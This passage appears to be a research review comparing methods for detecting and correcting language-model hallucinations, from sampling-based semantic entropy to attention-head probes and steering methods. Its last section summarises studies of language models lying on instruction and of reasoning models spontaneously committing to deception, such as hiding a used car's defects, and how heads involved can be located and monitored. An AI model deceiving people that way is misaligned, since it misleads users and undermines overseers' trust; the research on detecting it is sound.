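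SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a response sentence by sentence. A language model judges whether each of several other samples supports the sentence (*The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025). For example, a model might write a short biography of Brenda Johnston, then ten more as samples. If all ten support the sentence that she was a teacher, but only five support the sentence that she was born in Portland, the shares of samples without support are 0 and 0.5, so the second sentence is more suspect.

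### Why sampling suits confabulations

Confabulations depend on chance, so asking again tends to expose them. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 60 percent, ten independent samples will all give that answer only 0.6 percent of the time. At a probability of 99 percent, they will all give it 90 percent of the time.

When an answer is one token long, sampling adds no information to the output probabilities, because a single run already gives the exact probability of every possible answer. Ten samples can only estimate those probabilities roughly. Sampling is more useful when an answer has many possible wordings, like the names of Saint Basil's Cathedral, or when the model reasons before it answers. In those cases, the probability of one text is a poor estimate of the probability of its final answer.

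High semantic entropy can come from an open or ambiguous question as well as from missing knowledge. A model asked to name an Italian city, for example, may give ten different correct answers. Semantic entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the user receives. In the Brenda Johnston example, it is 1.03 whether the model's reply is "Portland" or "Boston", although the samples support Portland more strongly.

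### Internal signals and sampling on the same data

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ, which combines output probabilities with the attention of one head per layer, with several sampling methods. The table shows the average AUROC over four base models. Like semantic entropy, SAR samples several answers, but it gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning.

| Method | Runs needed | Question answering | Summaries | Translation |
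|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | One | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SAR | Several | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

RAUQ beat semantic entropy on all three tasks, but so did perplexity, which uses only the output probabilities. Those probabilities therefore account for most of RAUQ's advantage over sampling. The advantage was largest for summaries, where two good samples may differ in meaning because they mention different parts of the article.

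The results for individual question sets vary more. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, RAUQ's average rejection ratio over the four models was 0.60 and semantic entropy's was 0.30. On GSM8K, where the models reason before answering, RAUQ's was 0.35 and semantic entropy's was 0.36. This fits the expectation that sampling helps more when a model has many ways to reach an answer.

Some sampling methods did better than RAUQ on particular tasks. Semantic density measures how close the sampled answers are in meaning to the answer the user receives, whereas semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer that is. On CoQA's questions about passages, semantic density beat RAUQ in all four models, with an average rejection ratio of 0.38 compared with 0.29.

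Van Dijk reports a larger advantage for attention on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B. The probe based on how focused each head is reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. But van Dijk copied the scores for the two sampling methods from the paper that introduced TOHA rather than running them. The model and question set were the same, but differences in the questions chosen, the prompt or the grading could account for some of the gap.

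Van Dijk's probe also learned from labelled HotpotQA answers, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use no labels. When Ostmeier and colleagues moved a similar probe to unfamiliar question sets, its score fell by more than the 0.08 advantage van Dijk's probe had. The comparison therefore supports using a trained probe when labelled answers to similar questions are available, but it doesn't establish that attention contains more information about errors than repeated answers do.

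In the same table, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.55, well below that of semantic entropy. Perplexity did better than semantic entropy in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of these methods depends on the data.

### Missing knowledge and contradicted texts

Hajji and colleagues tested whether the best method depends on the kind of error. They call an error extrinsic when the model lacks or fails to recall a fact, and intrinsic when its answer contradicts the supplied text or adds to it. If a passage says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct but counts as an intrinsic error.

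For extrinsic errors, they used precise questions about Wikipedia articles and requests for information about things that don't exist. For intrinsic errors, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict common knowledge, or contradict themselves. They sampled ten answers per question from each of six instruction-tuned models. They also tested versions of RAUQ that replace a head's attention to the previous token with its average attention to the input or to all earlier tokens.

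Semantic entropy worked best for extrinsic errors, and the modified versions of RAUQ worked best for intrinsic ones. The contrast was especially clear for Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and perplexity 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the original RAUQ and 0.72 for the version that measures attention to the input. A model given two conflicting statements may base its answer on the same one every time, so its samples agree even though the passage does not support a definite answer.

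This result may overstate the advantage of attention. Hajji and colleagues tuned RAUQ's balance between attention and probability to maximise AUROC on the same question sets they used for testing. Also, all the questions about self-contradictory passages were unanswerable, so a right response had to point out the problem, while a wrong one named an answer. The attention scores may partly reflect this difference in form.

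With all the question sets combined, AUROC averaged 0.79 for the original RAUQ and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Combining question sets can make a detector look better than it is on any single set. For Mistral-7B, a version of RAUQ gave high scores to questions about invented things and low scores to answerable questions about passages. It was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones among the unanswerable questions.

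Kim and colleagues found a similar division between questions about a passage and questions answered from memory when they switched heads off. Their experiment bears more directly on disagreement between heads, because Hajji and colleagues measured only how strongly heads attended to the text.

Attention to a supplied text can't reveal every error that involves that text. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible false information. They sampled 15 answers per question from three models. When given the false passages, the models often got nearly all 15 answers wrong. They gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, yet their uncertainty about individual tokens remained low.

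In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election, and it then named him as president. The first token of its answer led the next candidate by 13.2 points, compared with 4.8 points when it answered "Joe Biden" without the false statement. Asking the model several times would rarely catch such an error. A detector that treats weak attention to the text as a warning could also miss it, because the model made the error by relying on the text.

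Whether a model is wrong to follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge depends on the task. Hajji and colleagues' tests require the model to follow the passage, while Zhou and colleagues mark it wrong for doing so. Neither sampling the model several times nor examining its attention can determine which standard applies.

### Errors that repeat every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that repeated sampling should miss. For each wrong answer a model gave when it always chose the most probable token, they sampled 15 more answers. If all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent.

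They counted these errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Larger models are therefore more accurate, but sampling can expose a smaller share of their errors.

The researchers then tested how well different methods distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The table shows the average AUROC over four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA. The probes use the model's hidden states (its internal vectors), and the two-model probe also uses those of a second language model.

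| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Output probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probe, familiar question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, unfamiliar question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Two-model probe, familiar question set | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Two-model probe, unfamiliar question set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because it is zero, the lowest possible score, when all the samples agree. If 92 percent of right answers also score zero, each repeated error ties with those and ranks below the rest. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.46.

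Probes trained on hidden states can still distinguish many of the errors a model repeats across samples from right answers, so an internal signal can catch some errors that sampling misses. But Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. A monitor trained on ordinary errors, most of which may vary between samples, could do worse on the repeated ones.

Different models tend to make different errors, and the two-model probe relies on this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be low partly because the larger model knows more of the answers.

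To use a second model, the researchers give it the question and the first model's answer, then train a probe on its hidden states. The final score is

s = (1 − λ) s_M + λ s_V

where s_M comes from the probe on the original model, s_V comes from the probe on the second model, and λ is a weight chosen on separate data. With λ at 0.25, probe scores of 0.2 and 0.8 combine to 0.35.

In detecting Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had 0.813 alone, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the original model's probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the score did not use the original model's hidden states. Those hidden states may therefore add little when a much stronger model is available.

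### False answers that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues offer a reason some errors are hard to detect from inside a model. Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, and a model can use that association to complete a true sentence about where he studied or a false one saying he was born there. The model may process both in much the same way.

They tested this on 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each answer, they stopped the attention heads from reading the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for right answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about that person. They called the other errors unassociated. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16 percent, were associated.

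The table compares how well different signals distinguish each kind of error from right answers in Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

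The internal signals missed largely the same errors as sampling did. The popularity of the person's Wikipedia page detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though it contains no information about the answer or the model. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be whether the model has information about the person, rather than whether its answer is true.

The weak result for attention is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues defined the errors. They selected associated errors by how strongly the model relied on attention to the person's name, so attention in those cases was bound to resemble attention in correct answers. The definition affects the hidden-state probe and output probability less directly, but they also did much worse on associated errors.

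An experiment with further training also suggests that Llama processes associated errors much like correct answers. The researchers trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly.

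These errors are most common in answers about well-known people. Among the most popular third of subjects, they made up 14 percent of all answers and 29 percent of the errors. Among the least popular, they made up 1 percent of answers and 1 percent of errors. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts could therefore look much better than it would on the subjects people commonly ask about.

Tan and colleagues' probes did better, reaching 0.81 on repeated errors from familiar question sets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheang and colleagues' result, because associated errors and repeated errors don't always coincide. Tan and colleagues also read the hidden state after the model had written its answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues studied the state from which the model predicts the answer. The model may represent an error more clearly once the answer is part of its input.

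RAUQ also misses many confident errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined the 20 TruthfulQA answers that it rated least uncertain and found that half were wrong. Of the 20 it rated most uncertain, 95 percent were wrong. In this small sample, a low score gave little assurance that an answer was correct, though a high score was a useful warning.

None of these experiments measured disagreement between heads on errors that the model repeats across samples. If the heads rely on the same strong but misleading association, they could agree on the wrong answer just as the samples do. Researchers could test this by taking questions on which all the samples agree and comparing the heads' disagreement on right and wrong answers.

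### Testing an answer with noise

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes a way to detect errors that a model repeats, which it calls stubborn hallucinations. It suggests that many parts of the network support a well-learned fact, while a memorised error depends on a precise arrangement of weights. If so, a small disturbance should affect the error more than the fact.

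The method first picks out the name in the model's answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". It then calculates the gradient, which describes how changes to the weights of the last layer would affect the model's penalty, −ln p, for producing that name. Next, it adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and calculates the gradient again. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where g is the gradient before the noise and g′ is the gradient after it. If g has a length of 2 and the cosine is 0.4, the score is 1.2. If the length is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is only 0.05.

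To test the gradient method, the researchers sampled five answers per question and kept the questions on which the answers largely agreed. The method's AUROC averaged 0.73 over two Llama models and three question sets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.65 for the better of two measures based on hidden states. On SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, the gradient method reached 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.59. On Natural Questions with the same model, it was barely ahead of a version of semantic entropy that counts samples (0.766 compared with 0.761).

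Semantic entropy did better here than in Tan and colleagues' study because the samples did not have to agree perfectly. Some errors still varied slightly from sample to sample, so sampling could detect them.

The gradient method's theoretical basis is weaker than its results. Liew and colleagues derive a link between sharpness and the gradient after noise by assuming that the gradient before noise is zero. But the length of that earlier gradient is a factor in the score, so the assumption would make every answer's score zero. In practice, the gradient is usually larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability, so the score may partly measure ordinary confidence. The researchers also measured sharpness directly and found it 2.5 times as high on average for stubborn errors as for facts, which supports their basic idea. However, the method may also flag facts that the model learned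 from only a few examples.

### Cost and access

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer that a monitor checks. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed the methods with Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, a common data-centre chip. An ordinary answer took 1.16 seconds on average. RAUQ increased this to 1.17 seconds, semantic entropy to 6.40 and SAR to 10.71. A company can reduce the delay by running the samples in parallel, but it still has to pay for the computation.

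To choose which answers to sample again, a system could use an internal score that takes little compute. Checking every answer with ten extra samples takes 11 runs per question, while checking only the fifth with the highest scores takes an average of three. Selective sampling would still miss any error with a low score, including many of the stable misconceptions that sampling every answer would also miss.

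Another option is to predict the result of sampling without doing it. Hajji and colleagues describe work by Kossen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's hidden states in a single run. These probes avoid most of the computation but share the main weakness of semantic entropy, because an accurate probe will give a low score to an error that repeats on every sample.

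Sampling has the advantage of needing only text. Anyone who can query an online model can sample its answers, group them by meaning and count the groups. Attention-based methods need access to the model's internal values, and the gradient method also needs its weights and a backward pass, the calculation that developers normally use for training. Tan and colleagues' second model is a compromise, since its probe needs only the question and the first model's answer. A user could check a closed model with an open one this way, but would need labelled answers to train the probe.

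Even with full access, collecting attention weights can take a lot of memory and computation. Storing every weight for a text of 8,000 tokens would take about 131 gigabytes for a model with 1,024 heads, at two bytes per weight. A monitor that works during generation needs only the newest token's weights, about 16 megabytes, but it still has to calculate them separately if fast attention software such as FlashAttention doesn't return them.

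The extra computation depends on the measure. RAUQ requires only each head's attention to the previous token. Fast attention software already calculates the total used to turn a head's scores into weights, so a modified version could return this one weight without storing the rest. The disagreement measure D requires every head's full set of weights for the newest token, and van Dijk's probe also uses every weight. A monitor of head disagreement may therefore add more computation than the small overhead measured for RAUQ.

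## Does making the heads or layers agree reduce errors?

Disagreement between heads can be used to detect errors even if it only accompanies them, but removing it can repair an answer only if it helped cause the error. Researchers can test whether it did by changing the heads during a run and checking whether the answer improves.

Making heads agree doesn't necessarily change the answer. Suppose three heads contribute −2, −1 and +2.5 to the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The total is −0.5, so the model favours the wrong answer. If a researcher replaces each contribution with their average, about −0.17, the heads agree but the total is still −0.5. Switching off the first head raises the total to +1.5 and corrects the answer, but the researcher has to know that this head is wrong, because switching off the third would lower the total to −3.

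Most direct tests change attention heads, and there is little direct evidence about layers. CoCoA penalises disagreement between layers, with mixed results, but it chooses between candidate texts and does not change the layers.

### Directing heads to the same part of an image

Li and colleagues, who linked disagreement between heads to invented objects in image descriptions, also built a correction called AFIP (Attention-Focused Approach for Improved Image Perception). It changes the attention scores, which softmax turns into attention weights. In each layer from layer 5 onwards, AFIP selects the few heads that respond most strongly to any part of the image. For each image token i, it then calculates

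Δ(i) = mean of |b_h(i)| − α × variance of |b_h(i)|

where b_h(i) is head h's score for the token and α sets the penalty for differences between the selected heads. AFIP adds Δ(i) to every head's score for that token, so regions that several heads respond to gain the most. A second step adds scores from an earlier point in the description, because attention to the image fades as the text grows. A gate switches both steps off for a head whose strongest text score far exceeds its strongest image score.

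For 500 COCO photographs, the table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. HGAI, an earlier correction by Jiang and colleagues, adds the average size of all heads' scores in the middle layers and does not penalize variance.

| Model | Uncorrected | AFIP without Δ | HGAI | Full AFIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.4 | 49.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
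| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.7 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 18.4 |
| Shikra-7B | 62.0 | 46.8 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 39.4 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 28.2 | 25.8 | 20.9 | 16.6 |

AFIP greatly reduced invented objects in all five models, mostly because of Δ. The other parts mattered less. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figure was 19.3 percent without the step that uses earlier scores and 22.6 percent without the gate.

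A model can also avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer objects. When Li and colleagues limited LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions to 64 tokens, its figure without AFIP fell from 55.4 to 22.4 percent, and AFIP lowered it further to 13.0. For the longer descriptions, AFIP raised the share of mentioned objects that were real from 74.0 to 91.3 percent, but Li and colleagues don't report the share of real objects that the descriptions left out. On POPE's yes/no questions, where the model can't gain by saying less, AFIP raised LLaVA's average accuracy only from 84.9 to 87.1 percent.

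### Agreement or more attention to the image?

AFIP changes both the image's share of attention and how much the heads disagree about where in the image to attend. Suppose two heads each give the image 20 percent of their attention, and split it 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 between two image tokens. Adding 1 to all four image scores raises the image's share to about 40 percent in both heads. The disagreement D stays at 0.368, because it is calculated after rescaling each head's image attention to sum to 1. Adding 2 to both heads' scores for only the first token lowers D to 0.21, but also raises the image's share to 63 percent in one head and 29 percent in the other. If hallucinations then drop, either the lower disagreement or the larger image share could be the cause.

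The variance penalty is the part of AFIP aimed most directly at disagreement, but changing its strength α changed the results little. HGAI, which has no such penalty, achieved about four fifths of AFIP's improvement on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This suggests that most of AFIP's improvement comes from boosting image scores.

AFIP also measures agreement by the size of each score and ignores the sign, so two heads with scores of +4 and −4 for a region count as agreeing perfectly. It gives the region the same boost as if both scores were +4, even though one head attends strongly to the region and the other barely attends to it.

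Some evidence suggests that more attention to the image isn't enough by itself. AFIP without Δ still increases attention to the image, through the step that uses earlier scores, but it lowered LLaVA's figure only from 55.4 to 49.6 percent. However, that step may add less attention than Δ does. A fairer test would add the same total to the image scores but spread it evenly or assign it to random regions. Li and colleagues report neither test. They illustrate the effect on heads with selected attention maps but don't measure D again after the correction. AFIP is therefore good evidence that changing attention to an image can prevent errors, but weak evidence that disagreement between heads caused them.

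### Switching off heads that favour a wrong answer

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, by a different team, also Li and colleagues, tests conflict between heads more directly. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must track a state through up to 50 actions described in a text. In the longest version, 78.6 percent of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers switched off one head at a time throughout the text and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen token fell at the points where these errors occur.

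Ten heads in early layers were essential to both right and wrong predictions. Apart from these, the heads that mattered most for right predictions were almost entirely different from those that mattered most for wrong ones. In contrast, right and wrong predictions share most of the later heads that write the answer. The competing heads act earlier and influence the answer indirectly, so a disagreement score based on direct logit attribution could miss them.

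Switching off any one of four heads raised the right token's average probability by about 0.6 on the wrong predictions. Three of the four are in the model's first layer, far from where the answer forms. With the head off, the model's 15 most important heads overlapped 93 percent with those it uses in ordinary right predictions. The right computation seems to have been available already but suppressed by the removed head. This is the strongest evidence here that a conflict inside the network can cause errors.

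The researchers built Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR) to use this during generation. They chose eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B that contributed to several kinds of error, and trained a small language model to predict which one to switch off in a given context. TCR intervenes when the entropy of the output probabilities passes a threshold. It switches off each of the three most promising heads separately and takes a majority vote on the next token.

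The table shows average accuracy in percent over seven tasks. In the last column, the researchers told TCR exactly where the errors were.

| Model | Original | DoLa | TCR | TCR with known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

DoLa, which rewards changes between layers, helped little or made results worse. TCR improved every model's average, and choosing heads with the trained selector worked better than choosing them at random. Simply blocking the model's first choice and drawing another token gave a small gain on one task and large losses on two others, so TCR does more than move the model away from an uncertain answer.

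For Qwen2.5-7B, knowing the error positions would add another 12.8 points, almost twice what TCR gained without knowing them. Better detection could therefore help more than better repair. Disagreement between heads might help find these positions, but the researchers used only output entropy, which would miss confident errors.

The selector also has to identify which head is causing the error. On the five tasks used for training, it picked a head whose removal corrected the error 79.6 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 80.8 percent for Llama-3-8B. On two new tasks, those figures fell to 53.4 and 35.5 percent.

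### Correcting one head against its own record

Switching a head off also discards anything useful it was doing. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes MAGS, a correction that changes only part of a head's output, and only when the output looks abnormal.

The researchers first sample several solutions to each training problem and keep the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For each head, they subtract its average output on the right solutions from its average on the wrong ones. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes most differences due to the topic. They then find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems. If the rows of the matrix B are those directions, a is the head's current output and μ is its average on right solutions, the warning score is

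d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

When d exceeds a threshold set on right solutions, MAGS replaces a with

a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one error direction, and the head's output along it averages 2 on right solutions but is now 7. The warning score is 25. With α at 1, MAGS moves the value back to 2, and with α at 0.5 to 4.5. The rest of the output stays the same.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 47.8 to 53.0 percent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.4 percent, or seven more problems solved. On GSM8K it gained only 0.7 points. Gemma-4-E4b-it improved on MATH-500 from 61.4 to 64.8 percent, but the 95 percent confidence intervals, 57.2 to 65.6 and 60.6 to 69.0, overlap widely.

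The MATH-500 gain for Llama may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried six settings on those 500 problems and 53.0 percent is the best result. Four of the six settings scored between 49.2 and 50.2 percent, a gain of 1.4 to 2.4 points.

MAGS compares each head with its own behaviour on correct solutions and treats the heads independently, so it doesn't make them agree. Using one head or three gave identical results at the two values of α where the researchers tried both. If the gains hold up, they suggest that an abnormal head can contribute to an error whether or not it conflicts with the others. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that it matters which heads change.

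### Copying attention from a prompt that works

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines a well-known mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when asked in a question-and-answer format, but it answered correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the activity of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying in the other direction made the successful prompt fail.

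Sandoval reports that any eight of the even-numbered heads in the 32-head layer were enough to repair the answer. Seven or fewer were not enough, and no set of odd-numbered heads worked. The repaired run combines eight heads from one prompt with 24 from another, so there is no reason to think that its heads agree more. The eight heads supply information from a run that already had the right answer, and a monitor would not have such a run.

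The even-odd pattern needs independent confirmation. Head numbers are normally arbitrary, and if 16 of 32 heads could repair the error, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about one in 600 million. The pattern seems more likely to be an artefact of the procedure. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful trials, but the model ran without random sampling, so repeating one prompt adds almost no evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about the prompts. In the main text, the question-and-answer format fails every time, but an appendix lists it as the format that works.

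Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the mistake appeared clearly in two. Copying the heads corrected it for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11, so the experiment shows at most that attention in one layer can determine one particular answer.

### When the heads barely affect the error

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* gives the clearest case of an error that can't be fixed by removing the head that seems to favour it. The study looks at model solutions with one sign error but otherwise correct arithmetic. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while calculating a determinant and got 323 instead of 83.

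The researchers replayed such solutions up to the wrong sign and removed different components at that point. For the MLPs, they removed only the part of the output that favours one sign over the other. The table shows the results for 147 of Qwen's determinant errors. The wrong sign's score was on average 5.19 points higher than the right sign's.

| Component removed | Change in the wrong sign's lead | Signs that changed |
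|---|---|---|
| Head that most favoured the wrong sign | −0.17 | 0 |
| Strongest single MLP | −0.46 | not reported |
| Five MLPs chosen beforehand | −2.52 | 24 |
| Five random MLPs, average of 40 sets | −0.42 | 2.1 |

Switching off every head in layer 77, which contains the strongest head, also changed none of the 147 signs. Removing all five MLPs together had a much larger effect than removing any one of them, but 84 percent of the errors remained. The combined effect was larger because several late MLPs push the sign in the same direction and can compensate when one is missing.

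In Phi-4, a monitor that used direct logit attribution to find the head responsible would have chosen one that hardly mattered. That head contributed 2.89 points to the wrong sign, more than any MLP layer, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect vanished when the experiment was repeated.

The conflict in Qwen was between MLPs, and it was useful. Two late MLPs push the output towards a minus sign, whichever sign is correct. Another, in layer 77, pushes against them, most strongly when the model writes a plus. According to the study, Qwen's errors come from cases where the push towards minus is unopposed. Forcing these layers to agree could easily turn correct plus signs into errors.

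The heads had some effect in at least one model, Gemma-3-27B. On integration-by-parts problems, switching off the late heads that favoured the wrong sign corrected or changed 5 of 73 signs. Switching off the late heads that opposed it raised the wrong sign's lead by 0.83 points. The two groups of heads conflicted, and removing the first helped a little, but the MLPs had a larger effect.

These experiments don't rule out a cause in earlier heads. In Qwen, the researchers tested 12 late heads out of several thousand, and only at the point where the model writes the sign. In the study of long reasoning chains, the most effective removals were mostly in the first layer and applied throughout the text. Late MLPs may write the wrong sign because an earlier head didn't pass on information from earlier terms. That would be missing information, but not necessarily a conflict.

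### When can a conflict be acted on?

The sign study also took the residual-stream direction that represents a minus sign and subtracted it in the late layers. On integration problems, the strongest version of this intervention changed 21 of Llama-3.3-70B's 26 wrong minus signs to plus, but it also changed all 24 of the correct ones. The intervention controls which sign the model writes without using any information about which sign is right.

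Even a more selective repair can do more harm than good if a system applies it to every answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a repair fixes 40 percent of the wrong answers but breaks 5 percent of the right ones. Used on every answer, it fixes 40 and breaks 45. If a detector flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones, repairing only the flagged answers fixes 32 and breaks 9, assuming the same rates hold for flagged answers.

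A conflict between heads is therefore worth acting on when experiments show that removing a particular head changes the answer, and labelled examples indicate that this head tends to be wrong in similar contexts. The long reasoning tasks come closest to meeting both conditions. A high disagreement score alone meets neither, because it doesn't show which heads are wrong. A system with only that score would do better to check the answer another way, such as with a second model or a calculator, than to force its heads to agree.

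When late MLPs determine the answer, as in most of the sign errors, changing the late heads is unlikely to help, and changing the MLPs may not help either. In determinants, Phi-4's wrong signs led by a median of 17.8 points, and about 15 late layers contributed. Subtracting the minus direction changed only 6 of the 173 wrong minus signs in these problems, although the researchers had located the responsible layers at least as precisely as in the other models.

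## Can internal disagreement reveal deception?

A model that deliberately states a falsehood must have some internal information about the truth, or the statement would be an ordinary mistake. One hypothesis is that this information conflicts with whatever produces the false answer. For example, some heads might raise the score of "Canberra" as the capital of Australia while others raise the score of "Sydney". A monitor that compared the heads could then detect the lie without knowing the right answer.

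No published study appears to have directly tested whether disagreement among a language model's attention heads reveals deception. The closest evidence comes from work on attention heads in image models with hidden triggers and from a small study of the layers of lying language models.

### Would a lie cause conflict?

A model could lie without any conflict between its parts. When the model is asked for Australia's capital, one head might retrieve "Canberra", another might pass on an instruction to deceive, and a later component might use both to choose "Sydney". These components do different jobs in one computation, so they don't conflict even though the output is false.

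If training repeatedly rewards the same false answer, the model may learn to give it directly, without first retrieving the truth. Its heads might then agree as much as those of a model that believes the answer.

Heads can also conflict when the model isn't deceiving anyone. A model writing a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia has to override the same fact, but the story is not a deception. In the earlier experiment where GPT-2 small had to complete "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", heads opposed one another while the model did what the prompt asked.

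### Heads and layers that take part in lying

Early work looked for the parts of a model that produce lies on request. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) told Llama-2-70B-chat to lie on true-or-false questions, then applied probes and activation patching to the outputs of individual heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, summarises the result as 46 heads in five layers, about 1 percent of the model's heads.

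Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a similarly small group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose questions that the model nearly always answered correctly, but nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. They then searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying most. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads made false answers about as rare as they were without the instruction to lie.

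Huan and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model as it prepared to lie about Australia's capital. At the tokens that start its reply, the middle and late layers favoured "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model settled on its answer. A measure of layer disagreement would count this as conflict, but the conflict is between two possible lies rather than a lie and the truth.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found a pattern that looks more like cooperation than disagreement. At each layer, they averaged the residual-stream vectors for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference as the direction that separates true from false. They did this once with prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be honest and once with prompts that asked it to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to diverge around layer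 9 and were almost opposite in late layers.

The model therefore seems to compute whether a statement is true and then reverse the result. Copying the activity of a few middle-layer heads from lying runs into honest ones produced both the reversal and the shift towards false answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also infers that models retain factual information when instructed to deceive and that later layers change the answer, but its probes can't establish the cause.

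The same reversal occurred when the model described where an object was from another person's point of view, which involves no falsehood. It did not occur in the same form for hallucinations, where the model separated true from false statements less clearly. The pattern may therefore help distinguish a lie from missing knowledge, but not from an honest change of perspective. Measuring it requires many honest and lying prompts, so a monitor could not calculate it from a single answer.

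In most of these experiments, the prompt asks the model to lie. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in five situations where deception was advantageous but no prompt asked for it, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. After selected sentences of a model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If one sentence raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, they treated that sentence as the point where the model committed to deception.

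The researchers selected 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's heads using only a card game. In the other four situations, they replaced these heads' activity at the point of commitment with activity from an honest continuation. This cut the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence by 31 to 77 percent, depending on the model. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads usually cut it by less than 15 percent.

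Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to predict these points from attention. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 in situations left out of training. Their inputs included the standard deviation of several attention measures across heads and layers, which partly reflects disagreement, but the researchers did not test the standard deviations alone. The most useful inputs measured how attention to the current sentence changed compared with earlier sentences. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, any advice in a maze game that did not follow a shortest path counted as deceptive, even if the model had simply made a mistake.

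### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

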